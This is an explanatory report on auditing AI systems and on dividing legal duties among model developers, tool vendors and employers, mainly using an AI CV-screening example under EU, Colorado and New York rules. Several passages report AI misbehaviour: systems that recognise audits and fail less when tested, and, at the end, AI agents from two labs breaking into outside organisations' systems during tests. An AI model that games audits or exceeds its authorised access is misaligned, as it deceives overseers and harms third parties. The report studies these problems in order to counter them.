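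Even 500 reviews that find no errors can miss problems. If 1% of patients are pregnant, for example, the 500 will include about five of them. Finding no errors among five patients leaves an upper bound of about 45% on the error rate for that group, so the physicians would have learned almost nothing about whether the system accounts for pregnancy. A review of prescriptions also leaves out patients whom the system wrongly turned away, and a reviewer who looks at a decision the next day can't see a reaction that appears a month later.

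The physicians may make mistakes too. Someone who has approved 90 sensible prescriptions in a row may not read the 91st very closely. The state could test this by slipping a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the review and counting how many the physicians catch.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions, started with more checks. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* instead describes a first stage of 250 renewals per drug class, then a random sample of about 10%. On Stanford's account, if the 250 were spread evenly over ten drug classes, each class would get only 25 reviews. Even if those reviews found no errors, the upper bound on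 each class's error rate would be about 11%. The state's medical board was concerned that the system would authorise refills without clinical oversight. Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) replied that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal.

### Undercover applications

An inspector can also apply to C with pairs of invented applications that match except for one detail, such as a woman's name on one and a man's on the other. This tests the tool and the recruiters together. Researchers used this method to study discrimination long before AI.

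Suppose the inspector sends 200 pairs, and C treats both applicants alike in 176 of them. In 18 of the other 24 pairs, only the man gets an interview, and in 6 only the woman does. If C had no preference, each of these 24 pairs would be equally likely to favor the man or the woman, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 2% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that C prefers men. To find the source of the preference, the inspector can run the same pairs through B's tool alone. If the tool ranks the two applicants in each pair equally, the recruiters are probably responsible.

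The method has practical limits. Four hundred similar applications might make C suspicious, and they waste the recruiters' time. Invented people also can't attend interviews, so the test can't go beyond the interview invitation. The EU's general market surveillance rules let authorities acquire product samples under a cover identity, so an inspector could pose as an employer to buy B's tool. It is less clear that this power covers posing as an applicant to C.

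### Auditing again after a change

Under the AI Act, a change is a substantial modification if the developer didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. B would clearly have to assess its tool again if it extended the tool to recommend which employees to dismiss, but not if it only changed the font. A new version of A's model is harder to classify, because B can't know whether it affects compliance without testing it.

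B could keep a fixed set of 1,000 old CVs and run every new version on them. If the shortlist hardly changes, B can keep using the system. If it changes a lot, or if one group's CVs drop further than other groups', B should do a new assessment. B should compare each version with the last one it fully assessed. If it compared each version only with the previous one, ten updates that each replaced 2% of the shortlist could together replace up to 20% of it, and no single comparison would show more than 2%.

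Developers can also abuse the exception for planned changes. B might write "routine updates to the underlying model" into its original assessment and never assess the tool again. An authority should accept such a plan only if it limits how much the tool's results may change.

### Scoring a system on how people actually use it

A standard test may contain a different mix of cases from the one a system meets in use. In October, *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) proposed certifying each deployment for a stated mix of uses and then comparing that mix with actual use. The certificate would state the highest acceptable failure rate, the level of confidence that the deployment stays within it, and an expiry date.

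In the CV case, suppose the tool misjudges 2% of applicants for office jobs and 12% of applicants for technical jobs, and the limit is 5% overall. If C tells the auditor that 90% of its applicants want office jobs, the tool is expected to misjudge 3% of all applicants, so it passes. If only half of them actually want office jobs, the expected figure is 7% and the tool should have failed.

deVadoss would discourage this with a penalty based on the squared differences between the declared and actual shares. C's declaration is wrong by 0.4 for each type of job, so the penalty is 0.4² + 0.4², or 0.32, multiplied by a weight that the regulator chooses. With a weight of ten times the value of the certificate, C would lose 3.2 times what it stood to gain. But if C declared 52% instead of 50%, the penalty would be less than 1% of the certificate's value. Small lies are therefore cheap, and no finite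 penalty gets rid of them all. The penalty only limits how much extra failure a lie can hide.

In 500 simulated cases with no penalty, the deployer told the truth 2.4% of the time, and systems that should have failed had a 46% chance of being certified. With a penalty weight of ten, that chance fell to 0.2%.

The proposal also addresses systems that recognise tests. Before any applications arrive, the auditor would randomly choose which ones to examine and publish the list in a sealed form that nobody can read or change. The list would stay hidden from both C and the tool until the auditor revealed it with the results. In one simulation, a system failed 6% of the time, above the 5% limit, but failed much less often when it recognised a test. An ordinary audit wrongly certified it 74% of the time, and a sealed audit did so 0.2% of the time.

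deVadoss also calculates how easily an audit of the average can miss a small group. If a system fails 15% of the time for 1% of users and 2% of the time for everyone else, an audit of 400 cases would pass it with a probability of 85%. Certifying the small group separately would require about 31,200 cases if the auditor sampled users in proportion to their numbers.

Repeated audits also create a problem, because a company that can retake a test until it passes will eventually pass by chance. In simulations of 24 rounds, with some systems exactly at the limit, repeating the same test produced at least one false certificate in 23% of runs. Making the test stricter each time reduced this to 1%, but only 21% of acceptable systems passed. A third method, which adjusts the strictness according to earlier results, passed 92% of acceptable systems and kept the share of false certificates low, although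 34% of runs still produced at least one.

All of these figures come from simulations, so nobody knows how well the scheme would work on a real product. The scheme also requires someone to observe the real mix of uses. For this role, deVadoss suggests cloud platforms and app stores, which would themselves need supervision. The proposal does not solve the problem that a deployer who controls how the sampled decisions are graded can corrupt the audit, or that a system can change its own mix of uses, for instance by discouraging a certain kind of applicant.

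A more basic difficulty is that somebody has to label each decision as a success or a failure. A physician can often do this for a prescription, but there may be no right answer to whether a CV should have been ranked 40th.

An expiry date is still a good idea. deVadoss criticises the EU's conformity assessment for lacking one. That criticism is fair for self-assessments like B's, but certificates from notified bodies expire after at most four or five years, depending on the type of system.

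### The Dutch government's algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the Dutch government's spending and operations, has one of the longest records of auditing algorithms in use. In 2021 it developed basic requirements for algorithms with government organisations, which had none of their own. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) covered nine algorithms from nine organisations, selected based on their effect on people, risk, type and area of government. Some did simple jobs, such as sending traffic fines to the right address, while others partly decided who got housing benefit.

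Three of the nine algorithms met all the requirements and six didn't. The court's news release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), lists the three that passed: the system for judging whether people are medically fit to drive, the traffic fines algorithm, and one that checks the regularity of benefit payments.

The failures were mostly in how organisations managed the algorithms. Six of the nine didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The migration directorate and the identity data office had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office also couldn't verify for itself that its algorithm judged passport photos correctly, and the police didn't check their crime forecasting system for bias. The court found that neither organisation could tell whether its system discriminated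 against anyone, but it didn't establish that either system did.

The state secretary for digitisation acted immediately, but the court called the response of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The court also warned against simply switching algorithms off. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. An authority that counted only the algorithm's errors would mistake this for an improvement, an error that deVadoss also warns about.

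For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the court then asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems that they were using, were testing or had abandoned. The organisations hadn't weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems, and only 5% of the systems appeared in the public Algorithm Register. The full Dutch text, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, counts 120 systems in use, and for 35% of those the organisations didn't know whether the system performed as expected. Sometimes nobody had set a goal, so there was nothing to compare the results with. These are the organisations' own answers, and the court noted that organisations have an incentive to classify their systems as low risk.

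In May 2026, the court (in Dutch, the Algemene Rekenkamer) published two more audits. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek JenV* covers iTrechter, which the police use to search sensor data for suspicious behaviour. The audit looked at how they use it on motorways, where cameras read number plates, the algorithm flags cars, and officers decide which ones to stop. The court checked 48 risks and found that the police controlled most of them well or partly. A prosecutor must approve each search profile, and no profile may run for longer than a year. This time limit is a simple version of the expiry date that deVadoss wants.

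The police had never done the data protection assessment that the law requires, and their approval procedure didn't consider indirect discrimination. The motorway team didn't record what happened after each alert, so nobody can work out how many alerts officers followed up or how many of those led to anything.

The customs service did worse. It uses risk profiles to choose which shipments of "strategic goods", such as those with military uses, to inspect. *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (2026) reports that the court checked 50 risks and that customs met none of the requirements for managing its IT. An unauthorised person could have changed the profiles, and customs couldn't have found out who did it or when. Customs also couldn't explain whether the profiles made inspections more effective. As in 2022, the main failure was by the organisation using the system, and it prevented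 the court from finding out how well the system worked.

### Recruitment tools in the United Kingdom

Between August 2023 and May 2024, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), audited companies that develop and supply AI tools for finding, screening and selecting job applicants. The law firm Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools* reports 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes. The companies accepted all the recommendations at least in part, according to ICO (2024).

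Here, both the products and the companies' procedures had faults. Some developers hadn't tested accuracy properly, and some tools collected more personal data than they needed. According to BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024), some tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and some let recruiters filter people by protected characteristics. Guessing these traits from names is unfair to applicants and makes bias tests less reliable, because wrong guesses put people in the wrong groups.

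These audits were voluntary, so the worst developers may not have taken part. Companies may also not have carried out the recommendations they accepted, particularly those they accepted only in part. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* adds that the ICO left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data, so the audits would not have covered a tool like B's, which is built on a general-purpose model that generates text.

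### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion. Every year, they must pay an independent auditor to calculate the tool's impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. They must also publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

Five months after the law took effect, 155 students posing as job seekers looked for these documents at 391 employers. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that they found audits from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

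This doesn't show that the other employers broke the law. They might not use such a tool, or they might have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. C could decide that its recruiters give the ranking the same weight as experience and publish nothing, while another employer with the same tool might have to publish an audit. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

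Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could mean the tools were fair, but employers with bad results also had a reason to keep them private. An unfavourable audit could help someone sue for discrimination, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fine for not publishing. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and still comply.

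The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called this enforcement "ineffective" after reviewing the two years to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls were misrouted and never reached the department.

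The comptroller's staff also rechecked 32 companies' published audits that the department had reviewed. The department had found one problem, while the staff found at least 17 potential problems. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviewing employers and watching demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

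The regulator clearly failed in New York, but the law was also badly designed. According to *Null Compliance*, the law gives the department no power to investigate proactively, and there is no central register of audits. The department therefore depends on complaints from applicants, who may not know that an employer used a tool. Better call routing would help only the applicants who do know. If every large employer had to declare whether it uses a hiring tool, and why it thinks the law does or doesn't apply, inspectors would have a list to check.

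The city also relies on self-reporting for its own AI. The comptroller's follow-up to a 2023 audit of city agencies' AI use found that the city had only partly implemented the recommendations by April 2026. Some risk assessments were still voluntary, and the city still depended on agencies to report which AI tools they used (City & State, 2026).

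## Dividing duties among developers, deployers and others

New York City makes employers arrange audits of hiring tools, which they often buy from other companies, while the UK's data protection regulator audited the companies that build such tools. Either approach can miss a fault, because different companies control different parts of the system. Legislators have to decide who tests the tool, monitors it in use, tells applicants about it and reports failures.

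### Reasons for giving a company a duty

A company might reasonably bear a duty because it knows about the risk, can prevent the harm most cheaply, profits from the system, or can afford to pay for the damage. In the CV case, these reasons apply to different companies.

One company may develop a model, a second adapt it, and an employer use it to choose nurses. The developer knows where the model tends to fail but doesn't know it is being used to choose nurses. The employer, who knows the jobs and the applicants, may never hear about a weakness the developer has already found. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) concludes that nobody in such a chain has a complete picture. It adds that the companies that adapt a model to the setting where harm happens are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer.

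Which company can prevent harm most efficiently depends on the task. Suppose a good bias test would cost the developer of a hiring system €200,000, while each of its 500 customers would pay €10,000 for a rougher one. Having the developer do the test would save €4.8 million. But the developer can't easily find out whether a customer's recruiters have stopped reading low-ranked CVs, while the customer could learn this in an afternoon from its own logs.

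All three companies profit, since A and B earn fees and C saves recruiters' time. That is a reason for all of them to share the cost, but it doesn't show who should do what. A can probably pay the most, which matters for compensation but is a poor guide to who should prevent harm, because being able to pay doesn't mean A knows what happens at C. If A had to answer for every hiring decision, it might forbid hiring uses in its terms, and vendors might switch to a less careful developer.

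Some risks appear only when different parties' contributions are combined. One example is the bias that Karvonen and Marks found after adding details such as a description of the company's culture. In the CV case, A built the model, C wrote the description, and B chose to pass it to the model. B is best placed to catch this problem by testing the tool with its customers' real descriptions, but only if C supplies them.

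The developer can't ensure fair hiring alone. Researchers still know little about how the choice of training data affects later uses, so Raman and colleagues reject the common intuition that a developer can ensure fairness by choosing its data well. A law that made the developer guarantee fair hiring would require something nobody knows how to do. For prevention, it seems best to give each task to the company that can do it well and require the others to supply the information that company needs.

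### Many hands and the nearest human

Suppose that for a year, B's tool ranks good older nurses too low. A's training data contained age stereotypes, B told the model to prefer "recent" experience, C asked for only the top 10% of applicants, and a busy recruiter never looked below them. Each company can argue that its decision was reasonable and that the harm came from the others. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, called this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

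According to Reed and colleagues, the organisation that uses the system may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier doesn't know it created the risk, or because the risk arises from how several components interact and appears only in use. They suggest allocating responsibility by each company's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm, while the regulated user (here, C) stays primarily responsible. Microsoft funded the research, and large suppliers may like a rule that leaves their customers primarily responsible, but Reed and colleagues also want to extend regulation to suppliers.

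Each party's contribution to a harm is difficult to measure before the harm occurs, and often afterward too. Specific duties avoid some of this difficulty. If the law required a company to test for age bias and it didn't, an authority could act without calculating the company's share of the blame.

Otherwise, the blame may fall on the recruiter, who is easy to identify because they clicked "reject". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash. A recruiter who has to approve the ranking of 400 applicants in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. They can't see how the tool reached its scores, and a manager may complain if they fall behind.

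An inspector should therefore ask whether the recruiter had the authority to overrule the tool, enough time to read the CVs, and information about the tool's weaknesses. If any of these was missing, C is at fault for the working conditions, and B may be at fault for selling a tool that relied on recruiters to catch its errors.

### The EU's division of duties

The AI Act gives most of the duties for a high-risk AI system to its developer. The developer must assess the AI system before sale, monitor it afterwards, run a quality management system, keep technical documentation for ten years, and correct or withdraw the AI system if it doesn't comply. The developer's instructions to the deployer must cover the AI system's accuracy, its known risks, the human oversight it needs and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people.

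If B were American, another company might bring the tool to the EU market under B's name. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, that company would be an importer, and a company that resold the tool further down the supply chain would be a distributor. The importer must verify that B has done the conformity assessment, written the documentation, attached the CE mark and appointed a representative in the EU. The distributor checks for the CE mark, the declaration of conformity and the instructions. Neither may supply a tool it has reason to think breaks the rules. They don't have to test the tool, though, so a biased one with complete paperwork could pass both checks. C could also download the tool directly, with no importer or distributor involved.

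Under Article 26, C must follow B's instructions and monitor the tool. It must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which should make it harder to blame an overworked recruiter. C must also ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative. If C has reason to think the tool poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and inform B and the authority.

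C must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If the decision significantly affects a rejected applicant, they can ask C to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. Public bodies and private providers of public services must assess a tool's effect on fundamental rights before they use it, but most private employers don't have to.

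A's duties come from Article 53, which has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. A must give B enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet B's own legal duties. This includes:

- the tasks A intends the model for, and its acceptable-use policy
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the kinds of input and output it handles, and how to build it into a product
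- the type and origin of its training data, and how A selected and cleaned the data

A must also document its methods for detecting bias in the training data, where applicable, but this documentation is for the AI Office rather than B. B could argue, with some basis in the Act, that it can't meet its own duties without this information. A developer that has signed the Code of Practice should normally answer such requests within 14 days. The Act also requires A and B to agree in writing on the information and technical access that B needs. This requirement doesn't give B more bargaining power, though, and a small vendor may have to accept A's standard terms.

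### When another company becomes the developer

Under the European Commission's *Article 25* (2026), a company can take on a developer's duties by rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by giving a high-risk purpose to a system that did not have one.

Rebranding is the simplest case. If a recruitment agency sells B's tool under its own name, the agency legally becomes the developer, even if it has no engineers. The agency and B can agree by contract that B will do the work.

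A company can change a system's purpose almost by accident. Suppose C's recruiters paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask it to rank them. The chatbot isn't high-risk, but ranking applicants is, so C may have become the developer of a high-risk system without writing any code. This depends partly on the chatbot's intended purpose, which the Act defines by the supplier's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. If the supplier advertises the chatbot for ranking CVs, the supplier is probably the one that made it high-risk. If the supplier clearly forbids high-risk uses, it doesn't have to help C with the documentation, and without that help C will struggle to do a conformity assessment.

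The hardest question is when a modification counts as substantial. In June 2026, the AI Office was still developing guidelines on this and on responsibilities along the value chain, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE.

The Commission has a separate test for companies that modify a general-purpose model. Its July 2025 guidelines treat such a company as the developer of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, the company's duties cover only its own changes. For instance, it would add details of the new training data to the original developer's documentation, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

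Almost no vendor will reach this threshold. Suppose A trained its model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which makes the threshold 3 × 10²⁵. B then fine-tunes the model on 100,000 CVs of about 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), or 10⁸ tokens. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, so fine-tuning a model with 500 billion parameters would take 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸, or 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. B would need about 10 billion CVs to reach it.

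If the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing it took to train the original model, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models.

The test spares thousands of small companies from documenting a model they barely changed. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how much a change matters. A company could undo a model's safety training with a small number of harmful examples. That would take far less computing than B's fine-tuning, so the company would not count as the model's developer.

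### Colorado's law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that required both developers and deployers to take care to avoid discrimination. The state first set it to take effect in February 2026, then delayed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. On 27 April, a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) says a pending legal challenge by x.AI could delay it.

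The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about employment, housing, credit and several other matters. The output must affect the result and be more than a trivial factor, and ranking is one of the law's examples. C therefore couldn't avoid the law by giving the ranking the same weight as experience, as it might in New York City.

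As the developer, B would have to describe the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data categories and known limitations. It would also have to explain how to monitor the tool and how people should review its results, and tell C about important updates. C would have to notify applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, C would have to explain the tool's role and how to get more information, including the tool's version and B's name. The applicant could correct factual errors and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 5,000 rejected applicants could use that phrase to refuse many reviews.

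When a review does happen, the law usefully requires the reviewer to be trained, have authority to change the decision, look at the underlying evidence, understand the tool's limits and not simply default to its output. Both B and C must keep records for three years, compared with the EU's six-month minimum for logs.

Neither company has to test for discrimination. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the new law removed the duty of care, risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) argues that companies may keep such measures because of the rules on liability. In a discrimination case, a court would divide fault between B and C according to their conduct. B would be responsible only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise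 provided for. Neither company could use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other.

Goodwin's argument is plausible for a company that expects to be sued, but many applicants will never find out how the tool treated them. The state also doesn't seem to expect much enforcement work. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, assuming that it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. (The law applies for only half of that year.)

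The law treats the maker of a component as a developer if it designs, markets or contracts for the component to be part of a covered tool, but not if someone else builds the component into such a tool without the maker's actual knowledge. A may therefore prefer not to know what B does with its model. Raman and colleagues, by contrast, want companies like A to disclose whom they supply.

### Open weights and autonomous agents

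If A publishes its model's weights, B can run the model on its own computers and test and edit its internals. But A can no longer see who uses the model or correct the copies. The AI Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover high-risk ones, so B keeps all its duties. Unless the model poses systemic risk, A doesn't have to give B the usual documentation if it also publishes information on the model's architecture and use.

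B might also build on a version that an anonymous user has retrained and uploaded to Hugging Face. If that user's retraining took less than a third of the computing used to train the original model, they aren't the model's developer under the Commission's test, so nobody has to document the change. Raman and colleagues would count a platform like Hugging Face as a provider because it makes models available to others. It could at least record where each version came from.

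Even the user of an agent may not know what is happening. Reed and colleagues explain that the user sets the goal, while the agent chooses the means and can bring in other agents. Suppose C tells an agent to find ten good nurses, and the agent uses another company's agent to check backgrounds. The second agent drops everyone with a gap in their employment, including many mothers, although nobody at A, B or C decided to do this.

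One approach is to treat an AI agent like an employee, whose conduct is the employer's responsibility. Reed and colleagues object that agents are less predictable than employees. They add that legal responsibility for human agents and machines usually depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. Under that test, nobody might be responsible if the agent did something nobody could have foreseen.

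However, C could foresee that an agent free to hire any service might do something unexpected. B can limit the agent to approved services and log each use, and C can require approval before the agent rejects anyone. The duty should therefore fall on whoever decides what the agent may do without approval. Most UK financial firms already set such limits. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of 105 firms had deployed agents, but only 2% had deployed any with broad autonomy.

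### Who does what in the CV case

The table shows the main EU duties that will apply once the rules for hiring tools start in December 2027, assuming that A offers a closed model in the EU.

| Task | A, the model's developer | B, the tool's developer | C, the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Evaluates the model, including for systemic risks if it poses them | Tests the tool and does the conformity assessment | Has no general duty to test, but checks the data it controls |
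| Document | Writes documentation for the AI Office and for B | Writes the technical documentation and the instructions | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Monitor | Keeps assessing systemic risks, if the model poses them | Collects and analyses data on how the tool performs | Monitors the tool and tells B about problems |
| Inform applicants | No direct duty | No direct duty, but gives C the information it needs | Tells applicants about the tool and explains decisions on request |
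| Report serious incidents | To the AI Office, if the model poses systemic risk | To the market surveillance authority | To B immediately, then to any importer or distributor and the authority |

C has to tell applicants about a tool it may not understand. B understands the tool better but never deals with applicants. Giving this duty to C still makes sense, because applicants know C and wouldn't know whom else to ask. But C's explanation can only be as good as the information it gets from B.

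### If C retrains the tool

Suppose C retrains B's tool on the CVs of 2,000 people it has hired and the ratings their managers gave them. C wants the tool to learn what makes a good nurse at C, but the tool may also learn the managers' prejudices. If managers gave lower ratings to people who had taken parental leave, the tool may start to rank such applicants lower. B's test results would describe the tool as it was before C retrained it.

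If this retraining counts as a substantial modification, C becomes the developer of its own version. Unless B's conformity assessment already covered the retraining, C has to test the tool to find out whether it counts, and that testing is part of a developer's job.

| Task | Before retraining | After a substantial modification |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity assessment and CE mark | B | C |
| Technical documentation | B | C, with B's help |
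| Monitoring plan | B | C |
| Developer's report of a serious incident | B | C |
| Human oversight and informing applicants | C | C |
| Documentation of A's model | A | A |

B remains the developer of the tool that its other customers use and must give C the information and technical access C needs for its assessment. The last row stays the same because retraining on 2,000 CVs takes far less computing than the Commission's threshold. However, C now needs information about A's model and may have no contract with A.

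C also takes over the developer's duties for faults that were in the tool before C changed it. This could tempt B to add a "retrain on your own hires" button, leave it out of the conformity assessment, and let customers who press it take over B's duties. An authority should expect B to assess any retraining feature it sells, with limits on the data and a bias test that runs afterwards. Retraining might also count as a significant design change, which would bring a tool sold before December 2027 under the high-risk rules.

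In Colorado, C would probably remain a deployer. The state's definition of a substantial modification requires a material change in the tool's use, and C would still use it to rank applicants. C wouldn't have to document the retraining for anyone else, although a court could consider it when dividing fault. The EU rule better reflects who controls the risk, since C chose the new data, but it is harsh on a small employer that pressed a button without realising what that meant.

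### What buyers know about the AI they buy

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed 196 financial firms for the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). According to Wraight's *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (2026), 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they developed themselves. For the systems they bought, 81% relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

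AI systems bought from vendors made up 39% of all the systems firms reported, but 53% of those they considered highly material, up from 35% in 2024. The regulators caution that the participating firms and the scope of the survey have changed over time. Among respondents, 54% had difficulty applying their usual rules for managing model risk to vendors' models. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the full survey had company-wide AI policies, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

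These are firms' own descriptions of their knowledge, and firms may disagree about what counts as "deep". But regulators ask banks and insurers about their models, and many of these firms employ people to check the models. An ordinary employer like C probably understands its tools less well.

UK financial firms remain responsible for checking their suppliers. Regulators were also due to start directly overseeing four large technology suppliers (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle) in July 2026, but only for resilience. This oversight might reduce the risk that a bank's AI stops working, but it doesn't help the bank find out whether its credit model is fair.

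C can still meet many of its EU duties without understanding A's model. It can give recruiters enough time and authority, keep logs, tell applicants about the tool and count how many women and men advance. An authority shouldn't accept a vendor's assurance in place of any of these. Explaining a decision is harder, because C can describe how its recruiters used the ranking but depends on B to explain why the tool ranked someone 400th. The model's written reasons may not reveal the real cause.

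Monitoring for bias is also hard for small employers, even with perfect information from B. Suppose 20 women and 20 men apply to a small clinic, and the tool recommends 4 of the women and 6 of the men. The impact ratio is 0.67, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 2.0, so the clinic has learned almost nothing about whether the tool is biased. If 100 such clinics sent B their totals and the rates were the same, the interval would narrow to about 0.60 to 0.74, and B could detect a problem that no clinic could have found alone.

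The AI Act doesn't clearly require this. Article 72 requires B to analyse data that deployers "may" provide, so a clinic might send nothing. B could make sending the totals a condition of sale, and an authority reviewing B's monitoring plan should ask why B hasn't done so.

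## What happens when a system fails an audit or causes harm

When a regulator learns that an AI hiring tool has failed an audit, it can make the developer of the underlying model restrict that model or make the company responsible for the tool correct it. It can also fine either company. These measures don't compensate applicants the tool has already rejected. They have to bring their own claims, mostly under laws that predate the use of AI in hiring.

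### From a dialogue to a recall

Suppose the EU's AI Office suspects that a company's model can help people attack power grids and that the company has underestimated the danger. The office would normally begin with an informal compliance dialogue. If the company's answers were inadequate, the office could send a formal request for information, which under the European Commission's *Article 91* must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline. The office could then conduct its own evaluation of the model.

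*Article 93* lets the European Commission ask A to meet its documentation duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can ask for measures against a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so alarming documents from A aren't enough. Oddly, the text doesn't set this condition for a recall, which only has to be "necessary and appropriate".

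A can also settle the matter by offering commitments, such as stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. The Commission can make these binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. This is quicker than a fine, but it may end the case without deciding whether A broke the law.

The Commission can fine a company for ignoring what Article 93 calls a "request". Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the limit is 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. If company A had a turnover of €40 billion, it would risk a fine of up to €1.2 billion, while a start-up with a turnover of €50 million would risk up to €15 million, or 30% of its turnover. The Commission can fine a company only if it acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds listed in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI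 Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include giving the Commission misleading information, so A could be fined as much for hiding a bad test result as for the underlying breach.

The European Commission's July 2026 regulation on procedure lets it order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, without waiting for formal proceedings. The Commission can do this only when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the developer has broken the AI Act. The regulation doesn't specify how long such an order may last.

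Developers generally have more time, until 2 August 2027, to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance, as WSGR Data Advisor explains.

### The developer's right to answer

Before it fines a company, the European Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence. If the company needs more time, it must ask before the deadline. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

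A also gets access to the Commission's file, but only after the preliminary findings. A's own staff can read the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Normally, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom A has named in advance can see the full file. This protects a company like B, which may have given the Commission confidential evidence about A's model. But A's engineers, who are the most likely to notice a mistake in a test, may not see the whole test.

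If the case began with B's complaint as a downstream developer, the Commission must hear B's views before closing it without a fine. The Commission can reopen a closed case if A breaks its commitments, if A's information was misleading, or if the model's risks change significantly.

The Commission has five years from the end of the conduct to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes an October draft with a similar time limit that would apply to AI from companies such as Google and Meta.

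### The first investigations

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative until then. The office asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions. It also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and downstream developers, so a company building on another developer's model could report that the developer hadn't supplied its documentation.

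In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported that the EU's AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. During tests, the two companies' agents had broken into the systems of outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The office asked developers about security, outside evaluation, and how they monitor the use of their models.

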